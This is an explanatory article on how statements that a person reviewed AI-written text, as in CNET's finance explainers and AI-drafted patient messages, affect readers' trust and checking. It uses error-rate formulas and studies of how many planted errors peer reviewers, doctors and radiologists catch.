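# How disclosing human review of AI output changes trust and scrutiny

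## What a disclosed human review claims

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to write text now add a statement that a person has checked the result, known as a review disclosure. For example, a clinic's message to a patient may end with the name of the doctor who reviewed it, and a finance article may carry a note that an editor reviewed it. A review label is a review disclosure in the form of a short phrase attached to the output itself, such as "reviewed by a doctor". An AI label states that AI produced or helped to produce the content, and may not mention human checking. Organisations use review disclosures to be open about AI and to reassure people. That reassurance may lead people to rely on the output more than the review justifies, and may lead later reviewers to check it less.

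### The CNET articles

In November 2022 CNET, an American technology news site, began publishing short personal finance explainers drafted by an in-house AI tool. The byline was "CNET Money Staff". Readers who hovered over it saw a notice, quoted in The Shortcut's *CNET comes clean about its use of AI writers*, which said the article was generated by "automation technology" and "thoroughly edited and fact-checked by an editor on our editorial staff". In January 2023, after the marketing executive Gael Breton drew attention to this, CNET moved the notice into plain view and changed the wording to "reviewed, fact-checked and edited by our editorial staff". The Washington Post's *A news site used AI to write articles* (2023) instead places the "thoroughly edited" phrase in the later notice, while the news summary *Generate Articles, Publish Errors*, like The Shortcut, places it in the first.

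CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, also promised that every story had passed an editor "with topical expertise". *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023), published by the news site Futurism, lists three mistakes in an explainer on compound interest that she had held up as an example. The explainer gave the first-year earnings on a $10,000 deposit at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300. It gave the interest on a $25,000 car loan at 4% as a flat $1,000 a year, although lenders charge interest only on the remaining balance, which shrinks with each payment. It also described one-year certificates of deposit as compounding only once, although some banks compound them daily or monthly. An editor could check all three with a calculator or a bank's website. While correcting them, CNET's staff seem to have found a fourth error.

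CNET then audited the whole batch, which by its own count was 77 stories, about 1% of what it had published in the period. CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* points out that Guglielmo did not say how many stories were corrected. The Verge's *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI-written stories* put the number at 41, or 53%.

Some of the corrections replaced copied phrasing. According to the statement CNET published after the audit, others fixed incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague language, and only "a small number" of stories needed substantial correction. The statement gives no correction rate for articles that staff wrote without AI, so it doesn't show whether the AI drafts fared worse. It does show that CNET had vouched for the checking of dozens of articles in which the same newsroom later found something to fix.

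The notice may not have been false. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Washington Post that if the editors really had checked the stories, this was "primarily an editorial failure". CNET said that editors wrote the outlines, then expanded, added to and edited the drafts. It said that in a handful of stories an editor had not properly used the plagiarism checker, or the checker had missed copied sentences. CNET's description does not mention editors comparing figures with a source, though some may have done so. Current and former employees told The Verge that few colleagues outside the small finance team knew the details of the tools or the human workflow around them.

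The case is evidence about how reliable a claim of human review can be. Nobody measured how the claim affected readers, and many of them probably never saw the notice under the original arrangement.

### Five things "reviewed" can mean

A reply to a patient shows how much the word "review" can cover. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 trial at UC San Diego Health in which an AI tool in Epic's medical-records software drafted answers to patients' messages. Physicians could start from the draft or from a blank page. One patient wrote that their knee was better but their elbow hurt. The draft welcomed the news about the knee and suggested that the elbow might need an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy. It also mentioned an upcoming appointment and stated that no test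 results were available.

The physician kept the sentence about the knee and rewrote the rest, cutting the draft from 103 words to 59. The physician explained that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without an acute injury, and that a proper examination should come before any radiation.

If a test result had arrived that morning, the draft would also have contained a false statement. The kind of review the message received would then have determined which problems remained.

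| Kind of review | What the reviewer does | What can remain in the elbow reply |
|---|---|---|
| Glance before release | Confirms that the message is complete, polite and on the right subject | The false statement about results and the x-ray suggestion |
| Language edit | Shortens the text and adjusts its tone | The same two problems, in better prose |
| Fact-check against sources | Opens the patient's record and compares each statement with it | The x-ray suggestion, which contradicts nothing in the record |
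| Expert judgement | Asks whether the advice suits this patient and what is missing | The false statement, if the expert never opens the record |
| Approval by a responsible person | Agrees to answer for the message | Whatever the approver did not look for |

Each kind of review does not include the ones in the rows above it. A specialist can see at once that an x-ray is pointless and still accept the false sentence about test results without checking it, while a clerk with access to the record would catch the sentence but miss the problem with the x-ray.

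Both kinds of error turn up in real drafts. Vinay Reddy, a family doctor at UNC Health, described a draft assuring a patient that she had received a hepatitis B vaccine, although the tool had no access to her vaccination records, Futurism reported. A reviewer could catch that error only by checking her record. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the other kind. A 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea, and the AI draft told her that the medication might require a change in diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. A fact-checker could find every line of such a draft defensible, because the error was leaving out the question about pregnancy.

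Omissions of this kind seem to be common. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that paid clinicians wrote to 300 real patient messages. With minimal instructions, three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers covered on average 26% of the content of the clinician's reply, and only 7% of what they wrote matched anything in it. They were especially weak at asking patients for more information. Much of this gap isn't error, since two good doctors will also answer the same message differently. Still, a good part of an expert's review is adding what the draft lacks, which a reviewer who only looks for false statements will not do.

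Unlike the other claims, approval involves no particular act of reading. It attaches a person's name to the output and gives that person a reason to look at it, which is what matters under some of the laws that depend on a claim of human review. CNET moved in that direction after the scandal by having staff writers rewrite the stories and naming the writer and overseeing editor on each new version, according to Engadget's *CNET's new guidelines for AI journalism met with union pushback*.

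A disclosure rarely specifies which of these activities took place. At UC San Diego Health, the software added a line by default stating that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named physician. In the elbow case, this line was already in the AI's draft before the physician reviewed it, with an Epic employee's name in place of the doctor's. The physician then reviewed the draft and edited it extensively. But Tai-Seale and colleagues do not mention any mechanism for removing the line when a doctor sends a draft unchanged. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, as summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

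Practice also varies between hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* reports that UC San Diego Health was still using the line in 2025, after its AI committee had debated whether patients needed it. Hundreds of other institutions have adopted the same tool without clear guidelines on telling patients, according to *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025). So two patients may receive similar drafts, checked with similar care, but only one may learn that AI was involved or that a doctor reviewed the draft.

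### From output to decision

Information passes from the AI output to a reviewer, then through a disclosure to a reader or later checker, and finally into a decision. In the CNET case, the tool drafted an explainer, an editor worked on it, a notice described that work, and a saver read the result and chose an account. Most of the information is lost at the disclosure. The editor knows which figures they rechecked, how long it took, and which paragraphs they did not recheck. The notice reduces this to two or three verbs, so the saver has only those verbs and the article to go on.

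The person who receives AI output after the first reviewer may be an ordinary reader or a later checker, who has a duty to check it again. CNET's senior editors became later checkers when they audited the 77 stories. A referee who receives a literature review that AI helped write is also a later checker.

People may trust AI output too much, and those who ought to check it may check too little. Either can happen without the other. A saver reading a CNET article, for example, has no duty to check it and often can't. Futurism pointed out that an article this basic would mostly attract people who know too little to be sceptical. If a notice of human review misleads such readers, it does so only by making them trust the article too much, since they would have done little checking anyway.

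A second editor may think poorly of AI drafts and still skip a page because a colleague has signed it off and she has forty others waiting. Her opinion of the page has not improved, but she spends her effort on other work. Conversely, a checker who is impressed by the label can still catch as many errors as before if she has to work through a fixed list of tests.

Checking less after a human review is sometimes reasonable, because a good review makes some later checks redundant. How many depends on the residual error rate, which is the share of outputs that still contain a material error after review.

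### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Trust is the expectation that the output is right. Reliance is acting on the output, for example by sending the draft, opening the account or taking the pill. Scrutiny is the effort spent checking it, which an observer can measure in minutes, sources opened or calculations redone. The three often change together, but they don't have to. A patient may doubt a message and follow it anyway because the next appointment is six weeks away, and a doctor may trust a drafting tool and still check the record every time.

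Warranted reliance is as much reliance as the residual error rate and the stakes justify, and anything beyond that is over-reliance. Over-reliance is easiest to see when people accept wrong output, because accepting correct output may reflect good judgement or luck.

Research can easily seem to measure how much people check AI output when it measures something else. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps researchers write systematic literature reviews and stops at set points until a person makes a decision. Of 63 people who tried it briefly, 22 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. That is worrying for a tool designed around mandatory checks, but the question was hypothetical, so the answers show what people expect of themselves rather than how much they check. The paper's underlying argument,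 which does not depend on that number, is that a compulsory checkpoint guarantees only the opportunity to check, and a person who clicks through it only appears to provide oversight.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and miss its errors, is one reason people approve AI output without checking it carefully. Farid wondered whether the AI's authoritative tone had made CNET's editors less vigilant. Futurism compared them to the safety drivers of self-driving cars, who lose focus when they have nothing to do. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses, because nobody tested these editors.

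Automation bias describes the reviewer's deference to the machine. A reader who accepts an article because an editor checked it is deferring to a person, which needs a different explanation. The two kinds of deference can occur together, so that the editor relies on the machine, the reader relies on the editor, and nobody has properly checked the article.

CNET's notice also combined an AI label, which may put readers off, with a disclosure of human review, which may reassure them. Comparing readers who saw the whole notice with readers who saw none would blend the two effects. To isolate the effect of the review disclosure, an experimenter has to keep the text and the AI label the same and vary only the sentence about human review. Neither CNET's audit nor the San Diego trial did this. The trial mainly measured physicians' time and the length of their replies, and it did not test how the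 disclosure affected patients.

### More drafts, the same hours

AI produces a draft in about a minute or less, but a person still has to read it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed how 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used such drafts. The software wrote one for every patient message, including the 80% that never received a reply, which gave staff more to look through. In San Diego, access to drafts was associated with longer reading times and no significant time saved on replies. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guesses that physicians will see a substantial benefit only once they edit less than 30% of a draft.

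Reviewers are under pressure to check less, because their employers bought the AI tool to save time and checking less is the quickest way to save it. An editor with eight hours can give each of 24 articles twenty minutes, but only two minutes each if the tool produces 240. The label "Reviewed by an editor" is true in both cases, even though the editor has checked each article much less in the second.

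Outsiders have trouble telling the two batches apart. At the Plain Dealer in Cleveland, where AI now writes first drafts for reporters, a staff member told Columbia Journalism Review that errors sometimes come up but none have been published. She may well be right, but CNET's editors could have said the same in December 2022, before anyone outside CNET had rechecked the arithmetic in its articles.

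## How much reliance a review justifies

How far a reader should rely on reviewed output depends on the residual error rate, which follows from three quantities.

### The residual error rate

Let p be the share of outputs that contain a material error before review. Coverage, c, is the share of those errors that lie in material the reviewer examined. An editor who reads only the first half of each article has a coverage of about 0.5, if errors are equally common in both halves. The detection rate, d, is the share of errors in the examined material that the reviewer catches. The reviewer therefore catches a share cd of all the errors and misses the rest. If they correct everything they catch, the residual error rate is

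p(1 − cd)

Some reviewers withhold flawed outputs instead of fixing them. Just as many bad outputs get through, but the pile they sit in is smaller, because the reviewer has taken out a share pcd of it. The rate is then

p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI drafts contain an error (p = 0.20). A reviewer who reads every draft in full (c = 1) and catches about a third of the errors (d = 0.33) finds 66 and misses 134. The residual error rate is 13.4% (134 in 1,000) if the reviewer corrects the 66 drafts, or about 14.3% (134 in 934) if the reviewer withholds them.

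These numbers are illustrative, but the assumed detection rate is not especially pessimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites work by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages.

A reader who takes the label to mean that 95% of the outputs are correct would expect 50 bad outputs in the thousand but get 134. The reviewer would have to catch 75% of the errors for that belief to be true. The review raised the share of correct outputs from 80% to 86.6%, which justifies only that much extra confidence.

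The belief that a reviewed draft is correct could also be true for reasons unrelated to the review. If the AI made errors in 5% of its drafts, 95% would be correct before anyone reviewed them. A label that mentions only the reviewer leaves out the AI's error rate, which may matter more than the reviewer.

Factories have long measured the share of shipped items that are defective, which quality engineers call the average outgoing quality. In 1975 Case, Bennett and Schmidt published formulas for it that account for inspectors who pass bad items and reject good ones. The software company SAS documents separate calculations for plants that replace defective items and plants that only remove them, though in its example the results are close, about 1.45% and 1.48%.

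The formula also treats a flawed output as containing a single error. The CNET explainer on compound interest contained at least three. If a reviewer has a 33% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, about 96% of articles with three errors would still contain at least one after review.

### When readers stop checking

Some readers check for themselves. Let u be the share who do, and e the share of the remaining errors that they catch. The rate of errors that get past everyone is

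p(1 − cd)(1 − ue)

Suppose that without a review, half of the readers check the output (u = 0.5) and catch 60% of the errors (e = 0.6). This lowers the error rate from 20% to 14%. Now suppose a review is added, and its label persuades most readers not to check, so u falls to 0.1. Readers then catch only 6% of the errors the reviewer missed, so the reviewer has to catch more than about 26% of all errors to keep the final rate below 14%. A weaker review leaves readers worse off than no review.

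| Share of errors the review catches | Final error rate if half of readers check | Final error rate if one in ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 14.0% | 18.8% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| 33% | 9.4% | 12.6% |
| 75% | 3.5% | 4.7% |

To break even, a review must catch a share of errors equal to e(u₀ − u₁) / (1 − u₁e), where e is the share of errors a checking reader catches, and u₀ and u₁ are the shares of readers who check before and after the label appears. This threshold doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. Even when a review exceeds it, the drop in checking can cancel much of the benefit. A review that catches 33% of errors would have cut the final error rate from 14.0% to 9.4% if readers had kept checking as before. With the label, the rate falls only to 12.6%, less than a third of the possible improvement.

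A fall in checking from 50% to 10% is steep, and the break-even point depends heavily on it. If checking fell only to 40%, the review would break even by catching 8% of the errors. The break-even point also depends on the readers' skill. With the original fall to 10%, it is 4% for readers who catch a tenth of errors when they check, because they lose little by checking less. For experts who catch 90%, it is 40%. The harm a label does by reducing checking is therefore greatest when its readers are good at checking.

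In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argued, about guards at nuclear sites, that extra layers of protection can increase the risk they are meant to reduce. He reasoned that the layers may fail together, that people may leave the work to one another, and that people may take more risks because they feel safer. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of these three reasons.

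Workers may check AI output less carefully even if they aren't lazy or biased. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of getting a task right. In the model, a better AI can lead some workers to check so much less that their output gets worse, and a small change in a worker's ability can move them from careful checking to none.

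Checking less may also be the right decision, since a reader's time has value. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives how long a sensible person should check, given how often the draft is wrong and how much harm a missed error does. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, while missing it wastes ten hours. Checking is worthwhile there if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

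With the numbers above, his formula gives a recommended checking time of about 16 minutes for unreviewed drafts, which are wrong 20% of the time, and about 14 minutes for reviewed ones. The review therefore justifies two minutes less checking. A reader who believes the reviewed drafts are 95% correct will spend only 9 minutes, which saves another 5 minutes but loses about 8.5 minutes on average to missed errors. Only the drop from 14 minutes to 9 is over-reliance, so a study that reported only the drop from 16 to 9 would overstate it.

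Lijo's model also implies that readers who know the true error rate and adjust their checking to it let through the same share of errors whether or not someone reviewed the draft first. The review saves them time but does not change the final quality. This result depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors, and it does not hold under other assumptions that Lijo tried. Still, it is a reason not to treat every drop in checking as a failure.

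### What the simple formula leaves out

Reviewers sometimes introduce errors into correct drafts. If they spoil a share s of the correct outputs, the residual error rate rises by (1 − p)s. Spoiling 2% would raise it from 13.4% to 15.0%, and in this example the review does more harm than good once s passes about 8%. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, that limit would be about 0.7%, so reviewers need to be more careful as the AI improves. Reviewers can also catch an error but fail to fix it. Huang and colleagues include the chance that a worker who catches an error then gets the task right, which they set at 75% in their illustration. With that figure, the residual error rate is about 15.1%.

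People sometimes overrule AI when it is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In another 13% the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time. So in every 100 cases, people rejected a correct AI answer about 14 times and a wrong one about 10 times. The balance may be better for people reviewing text, who aren't choosing between two answers and have no answer of their own to defend.

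The errors left after a review are also likely to be harder to catch. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and half are subtle, and readers who check catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, which averages to the 60% used above. A reviewer who catches 60% of the obvious errors and 6% of the subtle ones still catches 33% overall, as before. But 70% of the remaining errors are subtle, so the same readers, checking just as hard, catch only 48% of them. An experimenter who compared catch rates before and after the review might wrongly conclude that the readers had become careless.

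Training can have a similar effect on AI text. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an AI's explanations help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. The raters were also AI models, which the researchers had compared with 19 students. For one small model, the study looked at school maths answers that were wrong but had seemed right without the explanation. With the explanation, the raters recognised 72% of these errors at one stage of the model's training, but only 60% after it had been tuned towards answers that people prefer. A human reviewer who polishes the prose around a false sentence could plausibly do the same harm, by removing clumsy wording that would have prompted a reader to check it.

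A third difficulty is that reviewers may err on the same cases as the AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where clinicians working alone are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%. Clinicians therefore err on a fifth of the cases the AI gets wrong, so they could catch at most 80% of its errors, not the 90% or so that their overall error rate would suggest. The 80% figure also assumes that they never defer to the AI.

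In a 1986 software study that Amoei and colleagues cite, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Results from Berger and colleagues suggest that many people similarly make mistakes on the cases an AI gets wrong. When one person had rejected a wrong AI answer, a second person who judged the case without seeing the AI's answer rejected it only 47% of the time.

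Adding reviewers stops helping when they all miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, since the physicians studied by Biro and colleagues missed omissions about as often as false statements. Still, a detection rate measured on one mix of errors is a poor guide to the rate on another, so the formula should use the rate for the errors the AI actually makes.

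The formula counts a misspelt drug name and a tenfold overdose as one error each. Suppose that 18% of drafts contain a minor error that wastes ten minutes and 2% contain a serious one that wastes ten hours. A reviewer who catches 35% of the minor errors and 15% of the serious ones removes 33% of the errors but only about 18% of the expected wasted time. Amoei and colleagues recommend a separate and stricter limit for serious harm. Verifying that limit requires many cases, because if serious errors occur in about 1% of them, a hospital needs to examine some 1,000 to see ten serious errors.

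### Testing a label on right and wrong content

To find out whether a label misleads people, an experimenter has to show them both correct and wrong text, each with and without the label. Comparing how often people accept each of the four versions shows whether the label helps them tell good output from bad or makes them accept more of everything. A general question about trust would not separate these two effects.

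Signal detection theory, which studies how people distinguish a signal from noise, provides measures of discrimination and bias. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. The analyst converts the rate of each to a z-score, its position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Discrimination is the z-score for hits minus the z-score for false alarms. (Textbooks write it d′, which is unrelated to the detection rate d.) Bias is minus half the sum of the two z-scores, and a negative value means a general tendency to accept advice.

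Here is how two invented labels might perform:

| | Accept correct text | Accept wrong text | Discrimination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Label A | 90% | 67% | 0.84 | −0.86 |
| Label B | 88% | 37% | 1.51 | −0.42 |

Label A looks slightly better when tested only on correct text, but adding the wrong text shows that only label B helps readers judge which texts to believe. A label that appears on every output carries no information about which outputs are sound, so it could have label B's effect only by making people read more carefully. A publisher that put the label only on articles whose figures someone had recalculated would give readers a real clue about which articles to believe.

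Researchers have already used this design to test other kinds of notice. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people eight AI answers to medical questions, four right and four wrong. Some participants saw highlighting on the words the AI was least sure of. They agreed more often than people who saw plain answers, both with the right answers (89% against 83%) and with the wrong ones (57% against 52%). Discrimination comes to 1.02 with highlighting and 0.90 without, and bias to −0.69 with highlighting and −0.49 without. The study found no significant effect of the highlighting on how well people separated right answers from wrong ones, so it seems mainly to have made them more likely to agree.

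In the same experiment, another group saw a diagram of how uncertain each step of the AI's reasoning was. They agreed with the AI about as often as the group with plain answers, but they opened its links on 32% of questions instead of 56%. Measuring only how often people agreed with the AI would not have shown this drop in checking.

Overall accuracy is also a poor summary. Zhu and colleagues point out that a rater who accepts everything scores 90% if the AI is right 90% of the time, so they give accuracy on wrong answers as much weight as accuracy on right ones. With 13.4% of outputs wrong, label A would raise the share of good decisions from 76% to 82%, even though readers accept more errors.

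That trade-off might be worthwhile. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best threshold for saying yes depends on the payoffs. In this example, label A leaves readers better off if accepting a wrong output is less than about 3.8 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. This is probably true for a recipe but almost certainly not for a prescription.

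### What a rise in trust can show

The right way to measure a label's effect is to randomly assign readers to two groups, give both the same text, and show the label to only one group. But the labelled and unlabelled texts then contain exactly the same errors, so the label is uninformative and anyone who knew how the experiment worked would ignore it.

Participants don't know this, so they reasonably expect reviewed text to contain fewer errors and trust it more. Outside the laboratory, that extra trust would often be justified. In the earlier example, a real review raises the share of correct outputs from 80% to 86.6%. Participants whose confidence rose from 80% to 85% would be slightly underconfident, while those whose confidence rose to 95% would be overconfident by more than eight points. Both groups would show higher trust in the labelled text, and distinguishing too little trust from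 too much requires the error rate after real reviews, which the experiment doesn't supply.

This problem is widespread in research on AI advice. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain was forecast hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. Of 39 recent studies that found fault with people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one version of the experiment.

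*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the usual definition of over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect AI advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition doesn't distinguish trusting the AI too much from trusting it on the wrong occasions. They say that people over-rely when they follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would.

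People can rely on an AI too often or on the wrong questions, and the two problems need different remedies. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. The participants followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and a warning to trust it less would not have helped much with that.

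The share of wrong answers in an experiment matters for the same reason. Half of the answers that Villavicencio and colleagues showed were wrong, which is a sensible way to measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. But a participant who behaved as though only 13% were wrong, which might be reasonable for reviewed text in real life, would look gullible in such a test.

Lijo's experiment does have a benchmark, but its subjects were AI reviewers, so the results may not apply to people. Each reviewer received a short financial brief with nine figures, a charge for looking up each figure and a penalty for letting an error through. Given those amounts, a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error, and 30% did. Reviewers who knew the 30% rate let no errors through. Others, who were told the rate was 3%, looked up about seven fewer figures per brief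 and let errors through in 22.5% of their briefs.

Those reviewers acted sensibly on the figure they had been given, because a full check isn't worthwhile at 3%, but the figure was wrong. A person who stops checking because a label led them to expect 95% accuracy may be in the same position, and telling them to be more careful would not correct that expectation.

The missing benchmark has to come from outside the label experiment. Auditors would need to take a sample of outputs that were actually reviewed and check them thoroughly without knowing what the first reviewer concluded. By Lijo's rule, an organisation that wants to claim 95% accuracy with 95% confidence needs 59 outputs in a row without a material error. If the true error rate were 13.4%, the auditors would probably find a material error among the first eight.

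## How many errors human reviewers catch

The one-third detection rate in the examples above comes from a small simulation with doctors. In other experiments, reviewers caught from about a fifth to about four fifths of the errors. Much of the difference seems to depend on what reviewers can check the output against, and on whether they see the AI's answer before forming their own.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

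To count the errors a reviewer missed, a researcher needs another way of knowing they were there. Researchers usually insert a known number of mistakes into a text, give it to reviewers and count how many the reviewers report.

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch depends heavily on which errors the researcher plants. When Litvak built his test for AI reviewers, his first set of errors was so basic that the models found nearly all of them. He made the test harder partly by deleting material, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how its main measure worked. A detection rate for planted errors applies to real ones only if the two are equally hard to spot.

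Counting only the planted errors also favors a reviewer who flags everything. In Litvak's test, the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and the weakest made 125. He did not measure how many of those comments were correct.

Researchers can plant errors, measure what share a checker finds, and use that share to estimate how many real errors exist. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for published AI research papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It also flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen papers, and human researchers confirmed 263. If the checker finds real mistakes at the same rate as planted ones, the 60 papers contained about 438, or roughly seven each. The researchers considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, and all 86 had got past the papers' authors and any reviewers.

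In a second method, which needs no planted errors, two people check the same text separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, which suggests that the first reviewer detects 60% of errors. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

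The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than any other error. Usually the second reviewer is more likely to find it, because some errors are easier to see. Suppose a text contains 10 obvious errors, each of which a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 20 subtle ones, with a 10% chance each. Each reviewer finds about 11 errors, and about 8 of these are the same. The formula then gives a total of about 15, which implies that one error is left, when there are about 16. The estimate can also be too high, for instance if one reviewer concentrates on the figures and the other on the law, so they find few of the same errors. It is worthless if the second reviewer copied from the first one's list.

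### Journal peer review

Medical journals have some of the best data on planted errors. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses (25%). None spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

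Some of the reviewers had to sign their reports, and some did not know who had written the paper. Neither condition made a significant difference, and the average number of errors caught ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1 across the groups. One group received the manuscript in the journal's usual way, without knowing that it was part of a study, and its results were not significantly different either. So the other reviewers probably did not do badly just because they were treating the task as an exercise.

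Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers over several months, and each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which is 29% to 33% of the major errors in each paper.

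These averages may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may not list the other eight. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified the most frequently detected error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. For readers of approved work, the relevant detection rate is that of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection, which was below average.

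Training reviewers helped only a little. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that two groups given short training found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in an untrained group. Six months later the advantage had disappeared. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (Cochrane, 2023), a systematic review, cites a single trial in which trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. It rates that evidence as low in certainty.

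These results apply only indirectly to AI output. Peer reviewers comment on a manuscript instead of correcting it, usually cannot compare it with the underlying data, and have no machine's suggestion to defer to. Still, the studies show that qualified people can miss about 70% of the major errors in a document submitted for scrutiny. Some of what looks like deference to AI may therefore just be the difficulty of finding mistakes.

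### Doctors reviewing AI output

In the simulation behind the one-third figure, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes these four drafts. One had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

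At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error in the AI's drafts. Five caught the error involving ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four flawed drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

The patients were fictitious, and four errors are a small sample of what can go wrong. Doctors may also treat drafts differently in their own inboxes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots rarely used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they did use. This is somewhat reassuring, but an edit that only shortens a message would not correct a wrong drug name.

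The simulation also doesn't show how many of the same errors the doctors would have made on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this for diagnosis. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions on screen only in a random selection of them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 39% of the time if they could not.

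The 17-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If it is real, seeing the suggestion accounts for less than a third of the agreement with wrong diagnoses, and the doctors would have reached the other wrong diagnoses without help. They were more accurate overall with the assistant, listing a correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it. The research team included staff of the company that makes the assistant, and the cases were deliberately difficult.

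An older experiment with radiologists found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on the standard scale for breast scans, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

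The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Experience helped considerably when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. Some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category, so radiologists may have noticed wrong suggestions somewhat more often than these figures indicate.

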